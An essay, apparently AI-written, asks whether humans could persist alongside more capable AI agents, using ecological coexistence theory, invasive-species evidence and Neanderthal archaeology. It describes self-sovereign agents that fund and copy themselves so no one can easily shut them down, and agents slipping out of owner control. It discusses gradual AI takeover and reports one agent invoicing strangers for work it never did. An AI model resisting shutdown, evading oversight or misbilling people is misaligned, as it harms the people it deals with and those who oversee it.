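# Can Less Capable Humans Coexist with More Capable AI Agents in a Shared Economy?

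## What would it mean for humans to coexist with more capable AI agents?

For centuries, people have shared their economies with machines that do particular jobs better than they can. AI agents compete with people more broadly. An AI agent is an AI system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues goals over many steps and can buy, sell, hire or produce, for an owner or on its own account. If such agents came to do most things better and more cheaply than people, humans would be the less capable party in an economy they built for themselves. The question is whether they could keep a lasting place in it.

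The question is about an economy without open conflict, meaning no killing, seizure or coercion by people or machines. Ordinary lawful taxation does not count as seizure, because otherwise the question would exclude public support for people who cannot earn. The reason for such a generous assumption is that if people would lose their place even in a peaceful market where everyone keeps their contracts, preventing an attack by AI systems would not be enough to protect that place.

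Suppose a bookkeeper rents a flat in a town with cheap electricity. A company opens a data centre outside the town to run AI agents that keep accounts as well as she does for a tenth of her fee. Her clients finish their contracts with her, pay what they owe and switch to the company. To expand the data centre, the company offers more for the fields at the edge of town than any farmer could, and it buys so much power that everyone's electricity bill goes up. When the bookkeeper's lease ends, her landlord sells to the company too. Nobody has robbed or threatened her, and every seller agreed to the price. Land, electricity and customers have gone to whoever could use them most profitably. What happens to her next depends on whether she can sell some other service, whether she owns shares in the company, whether the town taxes the data centre and pays her an income from the proceeds, and whether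 her vote has any effect on that decision.

### Surviving, living well and keeping a say

"Coexistence" can mean three different outcomes for humans. The least demanding is that they survive. A few million people living on land that no agent had a use for would meet that standard. The second is that humans live well, with incomes comfortably above subsistence, the income or resources a person needs to stay alive. The third is that they keep some influence over the laws they live under and over what the economy produces and for whom. The residents of a rich automated country might live very well on a public income but decide nothing of importance. Later sections note which of the three outcomes each argument supports, because an argument that people would survive is easily mistaken for an argument that they would prosper.

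Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, argues that people would tend to lose all three together. Humans get what they want by familiar means such as earning salaries, investing, forming alliances, persuading each other and taking part in politics. In Grace's view, agents capable enough to make people unemployable would also be better investors, political strategists and persuaders. If those agents had goals of their own, resources would gradually shift towards those goals without any attack. Deliberate extermination of humanity would be only an extreme case of the same process, which could also happen "in a trillion small familiar ways". Grace allows one exception, which is that people could be out of work and still be safe if they managed to build AI that cared about them in the right way.

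The argument is strong where people have to win what they get by skill, as with jobs and debates, but weaker for what they hold by right. A child who inherits an estate needs no skill to keep it, because courts and police enforce the child's ownership. Much therefore depends on whether those institutions would keep defending human property rights and votes after human work stopped funding them. Grace thinks it implausible that people could be unemployable and still do well at politics, but that is a judgment in a short essay, and it does not address the difference between winning influence and already having it.

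### What AI agents can do in late 2026

How capable today's AI agents are compared with humans depends on the work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need for it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains this measure and wrote in March that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time on software tasks of about 12 hours. By November, the leading models could finish tasks of about a human working week, and that length was doubling every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Progress is less even on work that can't be checked automatically. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests for its own research, and its staff found none of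 the designs useful. OpenAI estimates that agents inside the company completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23 percent in March, according to *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026). The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor Ramez Naam (2026) calculates that the research tasks agents actually complete at 80 percent reliability at OpenAI and Google are 33 and 41 times shorter, respectively, than extrapolations from METR's chart imply.

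These findings are compatible because a model can work for the equivalent of a week on a problem with a checkable answer and still be a poor replacement for a colleague, whose job consists largely of deciding which problems to work on. The gap is also narrowing. OpenAI's figure for two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, and METR's staff rated the newest model's test designs "borderline above the bar" after rating every model "clearly below" it a year earlier. The question of coexistence is about a later stage, when agents are better than humans at most work, including deciding which problems to work on. We can ask what would follow from that without knowing when it would happen.

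### Agents with owners and agents on their own account

When a bookkeeper loses her clients to software, the fees go to a company owned by shareholders. The meaning of "humans against AI agents" depends heavily on whether a person ultimately receives the money.

Yang and Zhai (2025), in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, draw a similar line and expect most agents to be human proxies. A proxy is an asset whose owner switches it on, supplies its energy, benefits from its decisions and eventually retires it. Proxies compete over the interests of the people they represent. For example, one job applicant may use an agent to polish a résumé while another has none, or one fan's agent may get a concert ticket that another fan wanted. On this reading, much of the competition is between people who own capable agents and people who do not. Humanity as a whole is then fairly safe, since some humans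 collect the proceeds, but that is little comfort to the bookkeeper. Her rent rises by the same amount whether or not the machine that made the winning bid has an owner, though a government can at least tax an owner and a court can summon one.

Yang and Zhai contrast proxies with survival-driven agents, which would hold their own resources and use them to secure energy and improve themselves. They write that humans and these agents would be "two distinct species" competing for finite resources. An agent counts as survival-driven if its earnings go into its own operation and growth instead of to an owner, even if it has no feelings or wish to live.

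Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give the idea a more exact form. Their self-sovereign agent is a persistent system that meets four conditions. It works without real-time human oversight; it obtains and spends enough resources to keep running without a fixed human sponsor; it can move or copy itself between computers, so that no single party can easily shut it down; and it can change its own methods when circumstances change. The second condition comes down to a simple inequality,

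E[R] ≥ C,

where E[R] is the revenue the agent can expect over some period, such as a week, and C is its operating cost over the same period: running the underlying model, outside tools, rented servers, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. An agent that satisfies the inequality pays its own way. Once it has saved more than the cost of a copy, it can rent another server and start one, and the copy can earn and save in turn. At that point the agents form a population that grows out of its own surplus, which is why comparisons with living species are more than a figure of speech.

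No agent on the market has reached that stage, and Qu and colleagues say that today's agents depend on computing power that a human operator supplies. A small experiment shows how far they can be from breaking even. For *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven leading models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, running the models had cost about $2,800, and they had spent $360 on purchases and earned nothing. One model had invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 of work it never did. Three days is a short time to start a business, so the result is weak evidence of what agents could earn in a year. But the invoices are a reminder that a market where everyone keeps their contracts is an assumption, and that someone has to enforce those contracts.

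AI agents are gaining access to money sooner than they are gaining independence from their operators. In September 2026 the payments company Ant International introduced a business account from which agents can move funds within limits that the customer sets (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts*, 2026). The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that a digital currency wallet lets an agent pay without asking for approval each time, but that the operator can still switch off the servers on which the agent runs. It therefore rejects the claim, often made by promoters of such products, that a wallet makes an agent autonomous.

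Yang and Zhai think self-interested agents are unlikely to predominate, because they offer people little economic benefit and carry considerable risk. That is a reasonable forecast of what most companies will choose to build, but it applies less well to agents that start out owned and gradually become independent. Qu and colleagues point out that a self-funding agent could keep running after its operator lost interest or disappeared. They also describe intermediate arrangements, such as an agent that keeps most of its earnings and pays its developer a share of the surplus as a kind of tax. Even an agent that is still legally owned can be outside its owner's control, if it pursues something other than what the owner wants and the owner cannot tell. The distinction between owned and self-interested agents is therefore a matter of degree, and an argument that holds for fully owned agents may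 not hold for fully self-interested ones, or the reverse.

### Why ecology and prehistory come into it

Economists study who earns what in a market, but they usually assume that the people in it will go on existing. Ecologists treat the survival of any species as an open question, and they have spent about a century working out when two groups that depend on the same resources can both persist. Their vocabulary applies to an economy with little adjustment.

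A niche is the set of resources and conditions a group lives on. In an economy, it consists of the group's sources of income and what the group must buy to survive. The bookkeeper's niche includes her clients' fees and the food, housing and electricity she buys. The agents that took her clients depend on the same fees, and they need electricity and land for their data centre but no food, so the two niches partly overlap. The economist Anton Korinek describes people and intelligent machines this way in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, an article from the University of Virginia's Darden business school. Both absorb scarce resources to maintain themselves, he argues, and whether the resource is food or electricity, "the basic economic function is the same". Subsistence for a person and break-even for an agent are thresholds of the same type. Neither threshold is always low. *AI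 agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some AI researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for their coding agents, so an agent that costs little per task can still consume a lot.

Competitive exclusion occurs when one group disappears because another uses shared resources better, even if neither attacks the other. Suppose two species of grazing animal share a meadow, and the first can raise its young on thinner grass. The first species multiplies until it has cropped the grass to a height at which it can only just replace its numbers. At that height, the second species has fewer births than deaths, so it shrinks each year. In a market, the same thing can happen through prices. Agents that can produce more from a kilowatt-hour or a hectare can afford to bid more for it, and if the price of necessities rises above what people earn or own, people fall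 below subsistence. However, a weaker competitor can persist if it depends on sufficiently different resources, and ecologists can state mathematically how different they have to be.

Theory of this kind comes mostly from plants, animals and microbes, which do not trade, own property or pass laws. The Neanderthals offer a closer comparison for humans. They were a human population of Europe and western Asia who made tools, used fire and hunted large animals, and they disappeared roughly 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into their range. Theirs is the one well-studied case in which a close relative replaced a human population. "Replaced" here means only that one population disappeared and another succeeded it, because archaeologists and geneticists disagree about the cause. Possible causes include competitive exclusion, climate, disease, violence, the bad luck to which small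 populations are prone, and absorption, in which a population disappears by merging into a larger one that keeps some of its descendants or traits. Most people alive today carry a little Neanderthal DNA, so some merging certainly took place.

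## When can a weaker competitor persist alongside a stronger one?

In the early 1930s, the Russian biologist Georgy Gause put two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that lives in ponds, into the same water. He refreshed the water daily and supplied food at a steady rate. *Paramecium caudatum* was more common at first, but the *Paramecium aurelia* population recovered and kept growing until no *caudatum* remained. *Aurelia* won by making better use of the food; neither species eats or attacks the other. When Gause used different food and water, *caudatum* survived, so the outcome depended on the conditions as well as the species.

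In 1960 the American ecologist Garrett Hardin summarized the idea behind such results as "complete competitors cannot coexist", now the usual statement of the competitive exclusion principle. Complete competitors are species that depend on exactly the same resources. Even a tiny difference in ability between them is decisive, because it compounds. If two species start with equal numbers and one leaves 1 percent more offspring in every generation, it will outnumber the other by about 21,000 to 1 after 1,000 generations.

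The principle is not much use for prediction by itself. No two species are exactly alike, so an ecologist who finds two living together can always credit some difference with their survival. *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* (Johnson and Hastings, 2022) describes the best-known exception, the "paradox of the plankton", in which dozens of species of drifting algae share a single lake although only a handful of nutrients limit their growth. Part of the explanation is that other factors matter too. *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* (Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the principle. In a large class of models, the number of species that can stably coexist at equilibrium cannot exceed the number of factors that limit their growth, and these factors can include predators or separate patches of habitat. But neither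 version specifies how different two unequal competitors must be to coexist.

### Competition in two equations

Ecologists usually start from a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s and early 1930s. With the weaker species as number 1 and the stronger as number 2, they are

(1/N₁) × dN₁/dt = r₁ × (1 − α₁₁N₁ − α₁₂N₂)

(1/N₂) × dN₂/dt = r₂ × (1 − α₂₂N₂ − α₂₁N₁)

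N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of individuals in each species, and dN₁/dt is how fast N₁ changes, so the left-hand side is growth per individual. The rate r₁ is how fast species 1 would grow without any competition. The crowding terms α₁₁ and α₁₂ are the fractions of that growth that species 1 loses for each individual of species 1 and species 2, respectively. Species 1 living alone settles at 1/α₁₁ individuals. If α₁₁ is 0.001, for example, its growth stops at 1,000 individuals.

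The competition measured by α₁₂ need not involve fighting, since one species can harm the other just by eating the food first. The framework also fits nonliving competitors, and *Species competition* (Hernández-García, López and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of alternative technologies competing for a market. For people and AI agents, N₁ could be the number of people that human incomes can support, and N₂ the number of agents in operation. α₁₂ would then be the pressure that each agent puts on human livelihoods by taking customers or bidding up the price of land and electricity. Without measured values for these quantities, the equations can show which outcomes are possible but not which one to expect.

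### Can each species grow when it is rare?

Every population has bad years, so a species lasts only if it can recover from low numbers. Two species coexist stably when each recovers after becoming rare. Ecologists check for stable coexistence with an invasion test. They let one species settle at its normal abundance, add a few individuals of the other, and see whether those few increase. Then they repeat the test with the two species swapped.

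With the Lotka–Volterra equations the test takes a few lines, which Song, Barabás and Saavedra (2019), in *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms*, set out. The stronger species alone settles at N₂ = 1/α₂₂. The newcomers are so few that their effect on each other is negligible, so N₁ is effectively zero. Putting both values into the first equation gives the newcomers' growth rate:

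r₁ × (1 − α₁₂/α₂₂)

The weaker species can grow when rare if α₁₂ is smaller than α₂₂. By the same reasoning, the stronger species can grow when rare if α₂₁ is smaller than α₁₁. The two coexist stably if both inequalities hold, that is, if each species limits its own growth more than it limits the other's.

The growth rates r₁ and r₂ do not appear in these inequalities. In this model, a rival that multiplies quickly excludes the weaker species sooner, but its speed alone doesn't determine whether exclusion happens. This distinction matters for software that can copy itself in minutes. In practice, though, a species that multiplies quickly often occupies empty territory before its rival can, which also raises α₁₂.

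The test is exact for two species that follow these equations, but Johnson and Hastings explain that it can be wrong in either direction in more complicated models. Some populations shrink once they fall below a minimum size, perhaps because individuals can no longer find mates. Such a species might last indefinitely at normal numbers and still fail the test. In other cases, an invader grows at first but the residents later drive it out.

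A more serious difficulty for the human case is that the test assumes a settled environment. Johnson and Hastings regard it as usable when conditions change much more slowly than populations do, but with AI, conditions change faster than the human population. If the length of task that leading models can finish kept doubling at its late-2026 pace, it would double about a hundred times in a thirty-year human generation. The α's would change many times before the human population had responded to their first values. The test can therefore show only where a given balance of abilities would lead if it lasted.

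### Overlap and advantage

The American ecologist Peter Chesson rearranged the two inequalities so that they separate how similar the competitors are from how unequal they are. Similarity is the niche overlap ρ (the Greek letter rho):

ρ = √(α₁₂α₂₁ / α₁₁α₂₂)

The fraction compares the crowding between the species with the crowding within them. If the two live on entirely separate resources, ρ is 0. If a stranger of the other species crowds an individual just as much as one of its own kind does, ρ is 1. Inequality is the ratio of competitive abilities, which ecologists write with the letter κ (kappa):

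κ₁/κ₂ = √(α₂₁α₂₂ / α₁₁α₁₂)

The ratio is below 1 when species 2 is the better competitor. Chesson's condition for stable coexistence is then

ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

At an overlap of 0.5, the weaker species reaches the limit for coexistence when it is half as good as the stronger one. At an overlap of 0.1, the limit is a tenth as good. At an overlap of 1, the two bounds are equal, which gives Hardin's principle as a special case.

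The literature often calls κ₁/κ₂ a "fitness ratio". Johnson and Hastings think that name misleading, because biologists already use "fitness" for growth at low numbers, and they agree with colleagues who prefer "competitive advantage". If we write the stronger species' advantage as κ₂/κ₁, the condition becomes easy to remember. Multiplying ρ by κ₂/κ₁ gives α₁₂/α₂₂, which is the quantity from the invasion test. So the weaker species persists when

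overlap × advantage < 1

A weaker competitor can therefore survive a rival with an advantage of 1,000 only if the overlap is below 0.001. The advantage measures how strongly each side crowds the other compared with how strongly it crowds itself, not how fast it works, so an agent that writes contracts at a thousand times human speed may have a much smaller advantage in securing land. But if agents keep improving while the overlap stays the same, any overlap above zero eventually becomes too large for humans to persist. Both groups need energy and space, and a field can hold either wheat or solar panels, so keeping the overlap as low as a thousandth would take deliberate effort.

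Anything that helps a weaker competitor persist must reduce its overlap with the stronger one, the stronger one's advantage, or both. Animals reduce overlap by eating different foods or feeding in different places. Predators can have a similar effect if each attacks mainly one species, because a species then suffers less when it becomes rare. The advantage shrinks when something holds back the stronger species in particular, such as a predator that prefers to eat it. Ecologists call mechanisms that reduce overlap "stabilizing" and those that reduce advantage "equalizing." *On the sympatric evolution and evolutionary stability of coexistence by relative nonlinearity* (2013) describes how stabilizing mechanisms help a species when it becomes rare, while equalizing ones slow down exclusion.

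In an economy, running data centres in deserts on their own solar power would reduce overlap, and so would a law that reserved farmland for food. A tax on computing power would reduce the agents' advantage, but even if it cut that advantage from 1,000 to 100, people would still need an overlap below 0.01 to persist. If the overlap were complete, the tax would only delay their exclusion. In the equations, α₁₂ would fall if agents benefited people, and it could even become negative, in which case more agents would mean more people.

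### A worked example

Suppose we measure each species' abundance as a share of what it reaches alone, so that α₁₁ and α₂₂ are both 1. Suppose also that the strong species' effect on the weak one, α₁₂, is 0.9, and the weak one's effect on the strong, α₂₁, is 0.4. The overlap is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. The ratio of the weak species' ability to the strong one's is √(0.4/0.9), or about 0.67, so the strong species has an advantage of 1.5. The two coexist because 0.67 lies between 0.6 and 1/0.6. Equivalently, the overlap times the advantage is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, just under 1.

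To find how many of each there are, set both growth rates to zero:

N₁ + 0.9N₂ = 1

0.4N₁ + N₂ = 1

The solution is N₁ = 0.156 and N₂ = 0.938. The weak species persists at about 16 percent of the abundance it would have alone, and the strong one at about 94 percent. In the table, the weak species' effect on the strong one is fixed at 0.4, and only the strong species' effect on the weak one varies.

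| Strong species' effect on the weak | Overlap (ρ) | Ratio of abilities (κ₁/κ₂) | Weak species' abundance | Strong species' abundance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 63% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 16% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 2% | 99% |
| 1.1 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0% | 100% |

Coexistence is stable by the formal definition in the first three rows, since the weaker species would recover from any setback. Yet across those rows its population falls from 63 percent to 2 percent of what it would be without the rival. If the second row applied to a human population that would otherwise number eight billion, 1.25 billion people would remain.

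Those who remain would not necessarily live well either. At equilibrium, neither species grows, so the average individual has just enough to replace itself. This subsistence is normal for wild animals. People in rich countries, however, have had small families and high incomes for generations, so a stronger competitor might push them into poverty long before it reduced their numbers. The equations also leave out whether the weaker group has any say in its own affairs, so a proof of stable coexistence shows only that the group survives.

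Small populations can die out by chance. The equations treat populations as smooth quantities, but real populations consist of individuals who may happen to die before they reproduce. *Effects of niche overlap on coexistence, fixation and invasion* (Badali and Zilman, 2020) studies how chance can eliminate one species from a mixed population that the equations predict is stable. Both species typically last when their niches overlap little, but one disappears quickly when they share the same niche. Chance would matter little for a billion people, but more for a few isolated communities.

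### Scarcity, good years and head starts

The α's describe the result of competition but not its cause. The American ecologist David Tilman explained the simplest case, in which several species live on one scarce resource, like the two grazers that shared a meadow. Each species has a resource level, R*, at which births balance deaths. In a basic model, R* is the death rate divided by the rate at which an individual captures the resource. If both grazers die at a rate of 0.1 and capture grass at rates of 0.02 and 0.01, their R* values are 5 and 10. The species with the lowest R* wins, however abundant the resource was at the start. With two resources, both species can survive if each has the lower R* for one of them. Experiments with plankton have mostly supported the rule, but researchers have tested it less on larger organisms because a single resource rarely limits them.

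A species that would die out in constant conditions can persist when conditions vary. In the 1980s Chesson and Robert Warner proposed the storage effect to explain why so many similar fish share coral reefs. Suppose that two desert plants do best in different years. In its good years, the common species competes heavily with its own kind. The rare species has little competition in its good years, because its own numbers are low and the common species is doing badly, so its population grows. In the traditional account, long-lived seeds preserve those gains through the bad years, although Johnson and Hastings argue that the effect has little to do with such storage. Stevenson (2022), in *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem*, simulated fast-breeding and slow-breeding foragers on a grid of 2,500 cells. In constant conditions the fast breeders always drove out the slow ones.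 When winters interrupted the food supply, the slow breeders entered them with larger reserves while the fast breeders crashed and then rebounded, and the two could coexist, but only within a narrow range of settings. People could likewise live through lean years on savings, but only if there are other years when their work is in demand. Variation would not help them if agents did better in both booms and slumps.

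Sometimes the outcome depends on who arrives first, which ecologists call a priority effect. It occurs when each species harms the other more than it harms itself. The formula for ρ then gives a value above 1, and neither species can invade once the other has settled. For example, certain tree-dwelling ants lose to a stronger species in direct competition, but if they colonize a tree first, they change its shape and make it less suitable for other ants. Humans have a similar head start over AI agents, since they already own the land and have written the laws to suit themselves. But in the Lotka–Volterra equations, the incumbent can keep out a stronger newcomer only while the newcomer's advantage is smaller than ρ. To keep out a newcomer with an advantage of 1,000, each species would have to harm the other, on average, more than 1,000 times as much as it harms itself. A legal system might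 conceivably be that one-sided, but only while someone enforces it.

### Are overlap and advantage really separate?

Song and colleagues show that overlap and advantage generally can't be changed independently, so a government could not expect to reduce one and leave the other alone. They derived each α from a model in which two species consume several resources, based on what the species eat and how efficiently they eat it. Changing a species' diet changed both overlap (ρ) and advantage (κ₁/κ₂), in ways that depended sensitively on the details. A change that reduced overlap could even make coexistence harder. Song and colleagues conclude that overlap and advantage are better seen as combined effects of the underlying biology than as separate causes.

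Johnson and Hastings accept the analysis but don't think it undermines the framework. They reply that scientific concepts often depend on one another, and that ecology and evolution are still worth telling apart although each affects the other. Ecologists have also long known that the same α's go into both formulas. They think the condition's narrow scope is a worse problem. It works only for two species at a time, and no simple inequality replaces it for three or more. It also applies only to models that resemble the Lotka–Volterra equations.

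Both sides have a point, because they are concerned with different uses of the theory. The inequality remains exact for two species, so a rival with an advantage of 1,000 still excludes a species whose overlap with it is only 0.01. The criticism matters when someone proposes to change one of the numbers, because the other may change too. In the worked example, the weak species had an overlap of 0.6 with a rival whose advantage was 1.5. Suppose it moves to a separate but poorer food supply, which reduces the overlap to 0.5 but raises the rival's advantage to 2.1. The product rises from 0.9 to 1.05, which is above 1, so the weak species dies out. A plan to settle people on land that agents do not want could fail for the same reason if the land is also poor for people.

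Restricting the model to two species also limits its use for economic questions. Humans include both landowners and tenants, and agents will differ from one another as much as companies do. Even if humans persist as a group, some groups of humans may not.

### Do stronger competitors cause extinctions in nature?

Ecologists can measure overlap and advantage by growing plants together at different densities. *A native annual forb locally excludes a closely related introduced species* reports such an experiment on two small flowering plants, the native *Plectritis congesta* and the introduced *Valerianella locusta*, in wet and dry soil. In both soils, *Plectritis* could invade patches full of *Valerianella*, and the measurements implied that it would exclude *Valerianella* locally. In the wild, however, both grow in the same remnants of oak savanna. Such tests are uncommon. In 2010, Adam Siepielski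 and Mark McPeek reviewed 323 papers on coexistence and found only ten that had carried out an invasion test or shown that a species grows faster when it is scarce.

Introduced species offer evidence on a larger scale. For centuries people have carried plants and animals to new places, and many turned out to be stronger competitors than the native species. If competitive exclusion were common, these introductions should have caused many extinctions.

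Invasive species have contributed to many extinctions, but competitors are responsible for few of them. Invaders were among the causes for about a third of the animal species known to have died out worldwide (261 of 782) and a quarter of the plant species (39 of 153), according to *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* (2020). The same article concludes that introduced predators are far more likely than introduced competitors to drive a native species extinct. The biologists Dov Sax and Steven Gaines examined every documented vertebrate extinction linked to an invasive species and found that four-fifths involved a predator such as a fox, cat or rat, The New York Times reported in 2008. They found little sign that competition caused extinctions. Cats alone account for at least 14 percent of vertebrate extinctions on islands, according to *Reduced vertebrate diversity independent of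 spatial scale following feral swine invasions*. Davis (2003), in *Biotic Globalization*, judged that competition from introduced species was unlikely to be a common cause of extinction worldwide, or even within most local communities, compared with predation and habitat loss.

Sax explained the difference by saying that "if you can eat something, you can eat it everywhere it lives". To eliminate a native species, a competitor has to be better everywhere, and part of the range is usually too wet or too salty for the newcomer, so the native species retreats there. Competition still does a good deal of damage without causing extinction. Introduced fire ants reduced the diversity of native ants by 70 percent where researchers studied them, although fire ants also attack other ants, so not all of that loss came from competition for food.

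When species only compete, without predation (the equivalent here of open conflict), the weaker ones have usually survived somewhere, which is the most encouraging evidence ecology offers the weaker side. However, most introduced species have only a moderate advantage, and their strengths come with weaknesses. A plant that grows tall in rich soil, for example, tends to do poorly in thin soil. *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* (2018) models an invader that escapes such limits. In its starting model, weaker competitors survive because they colonize empty ground more quickly. An invader that has left its natural enemies behind, and that people keep bringing in, can be both a strong competitor and a quick colonizer. It can eventually drive similar natives to local extinction, especially if the environment is changing at the same time. AI agents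 would resemble this invader more than they would an ordinary weed, because a program that is good at a task can be running in every city the same afternoon, and there may be few parts of the economy where it can't operate.

### Slow exclusion and the squirrels

Another reply to the field evidence is that the extinctions are still to come. Ecologists use the term "extinction debt" for species that are still present although the conditions they need to persist are gone. Clark and colleagues note that it can be hard to tell from abundance records whether a community has settled or is still in transition. *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions* (2016) attributes the unclear link between introduced plants and extinctions partly to unsuitable data and records that are too short. It adds that people manage many invasive plants, which may have prevented some losses.

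In Stevenson's simulation, foragers eight times as likely to reproduce as the residents took an average of 654 generations to eliminate them, even though the residents' extinction was inevitable. Invaders about five times as likely to reproduce took 1,223 generations. These figures depend on the simulation's settings, but for a plant with one generation a year, either period would be longer than the five centuries since Europeans began carrying species across the Atlantic.

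Extinction debt is a reasonable worry but a poor argument on its own, because no amount of survival so far could count against it. Ecologists can check for it by applying the invasion test again, to see whether the native species still increases when it is scarce. Until they have done that for many more species, the field evidence supports only the claim that competition alone rarely causes extinction within a few centuries. That would be some comfort to people alive when stronger agents arrive, but less to their descendants, and extinction could happen sooner if agents keep improving.

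Britain's squirrels are probably the most familiar case of a stronger competitor pushing out a weaker one. People brought grey squirrels from North America in the nineteenth century, and the greys have since replaced the native red squirrel across most of England and Wales. Greys make better use of acorns and live at higher densities in broadleaved woods, while reds survive best in conifer forests, where the greys' advantage is smaller. This fits Chesson's condition. But greys also carry squirrelpox, a virus that seldom harms them and kills most of the reds that catch it, and reds have disappeared much faster where it is present. In northern Italy greys have replaced reds without the virus, so competition alone can be enough, but the role of disease in Britain means the case is not a clean example of exclusion by competition. It is also a reason to be careful about assuming away conflict,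 because an unintended side effect can decide the outcome between two groups that never fight.

### The argument from large animals

*Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses humans as an example of what a more capable species does to less capable ones. It points out that extinctions, mostly of large mammals, followed soon after people reached new continents and islands. The post treats these animals as direct or indirect competitors of humans and infers that intelligent agents can "outcompete" others to extinction. Its hopeful exceptions are Africa's large animals, which had evolved alongside people and mostly survived, and dogs, which formed a partnership with humans.

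The post does not mention hunting. People killed large animals for meat, and a species that bears one calf every few years can die out even if hunters take only a few more each year than it can replace. The pattern the post describes fits predation at least as well as competition. Large animals were the most rewarding prey and the slowest to recover, and those in Africa had had a very long time to learn to avoid human hunters. Mammoths did not die out because people outcompeted them for grass. If hunting was a major cause of these extinctions, they belong with those caused by cats and rats and are weak evidence about a world without killing or seizure.

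Clearing land for farms is a closer parallel. A farmer who drains a marsh usually has nothing against the frogs, but the land is worth more to the farmer as a field. Habitat loss of this kind is one of the causes that Davis ranks above competition from introduced species. The farmer is in effect competing with the frogs for land, with an enormous advantage, and drainage leaves no part of the marsh too wet to farm. Unlike frogs, people can own land and sell it or refuse to sell, so how far the comparison applies to them depends on whether their property rights hold and on what they can still afford.

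## What does the physical evidence say about how Neanderthals disappeared?

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for about 390,000 years, longer than our own species has existed. Their oldest known remains are at least 430,000 years old, and the youngest that most specialists accept are about 40,000 years old. Modern humans evolved in Africa about 300,000 years ago. A few groups reached the Middle East early, but the expansion that led to today's populations outside Africa began only after about 60,000 years ago. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (Sümer, Rougier and colleagues, 2024) places modern humans in Europe more than 45,000 years ago and estimates that they overlapped with Neanderthals there for at least 5,000 years.

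Neanderthals and modern humans could live on the same continent without meeting everywhere. In Live Science's *Did modern humans wipe out the Neanderthals?*, the archaeologist Tom Higham explains that modern humans seem to have entered some regions after the Neanderthals had gone, while in others the two lived at the same time and interbred. Belgium has many late Neanderthal sites, and modern humans were living about 600 km to the east, at Ranis in Germany, at roughly the same time. But Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* that the dates of bone tools suggest the two never shared Belgium. If the Neanderthals had already gone from a region when modern humans arrived, modern humans can't have outcompeted them there.

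Radiocarbon dates from this period can easily be wrong by thousands of years. The radiocarbon in a dead bone halves every 5,730 years, so less than half of one percent is left after 45,000 years. If 1 percent of the carbon in such a sample is modern, from varnish for example, the bone will appear to be about 35,000 years old. A Neanderthal tooth from Goyet, a Belgian cave, was dated to 36,000 to 37,000 years ago. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) compared the tooth's mitochondrial DNA, the small part of the genome that people inherit only from their mothers, with that of a bone from the same cave that is 42,000 to 43,000 years old. The two sequences were identical, so the tooth is probably older than its date suggests. Claims that Neanderthals survived in southern Spain until 37,000 years ago or later are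 in doubt for similar reasons.

### Wounds and butchered bones

If modern humans killed off the Neanderthals, their disappearance is little evidence about competition without open conflict. Two injured skeletons are usually cited as possible evidence of such killing. Shanidar 3, an older man from Shanidar Cave in Iraq who lived about 50,000 years ago, had a partly healed stab wound in a left rib. A young man from Saint-Césaire in France had a fracture in the top of his skull from a sharp implement.

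In 2009 the anthropologist Steven Churchill and colleagues drove stone points into pig carcasses to find out what had wounded Shanidar 3. The damage to his rib best matched a light weapon that struck with little energy, such as a thrown spear. Archaeologists have found no unambiguous long-range weapons made by Neanderthals, so such a spear would point to a modern human attacker. But a knife or an accident could also have caused the wound. Nothing on either skeleton identifies an attacker, and both men lived long enough for the bone to begin healing, so it is unclear whether the wounds killed them.

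The remains at Goyet are much stronger evidence of violence. *Highly selective cannibalism in the Late Pleistocene of Northern Europe* (Cosnefroy, Crevecoeur and colleagues, 2025) identifies at least six individuals among 101 Neanderthal bones and teeth that are 41,000 to 45,000 years old. Four were women or adolescent girls, one was a child and one was a newborn boy. Nearly a third of the remains have butchery marks. Someone cut off the flesh, cracked the bones for marrow and used some of the pieces to sharpen stone tools. Horse and reindeer bones from the cave have the same marks, which suggests that the victims were food. The sulphur in the victims' bones, which reflects where their food came from, shows that they were not local.

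Cosnefroy and colleagues tested whether such a group could have arisen by chance. They drew six people at random from model populations of 60, and repeated this 10,000 times. Four females, no adult males and two children came up in at most 1.8 percent of draws. Any exact mix of people is uncommon, but the mix of victims at El Sidrón, a Spanish cave with another set of cannibalized Neanderthals, came up at least three times as often in every model. The team infers that the attackers chose the weaker members of one or more outside groups.

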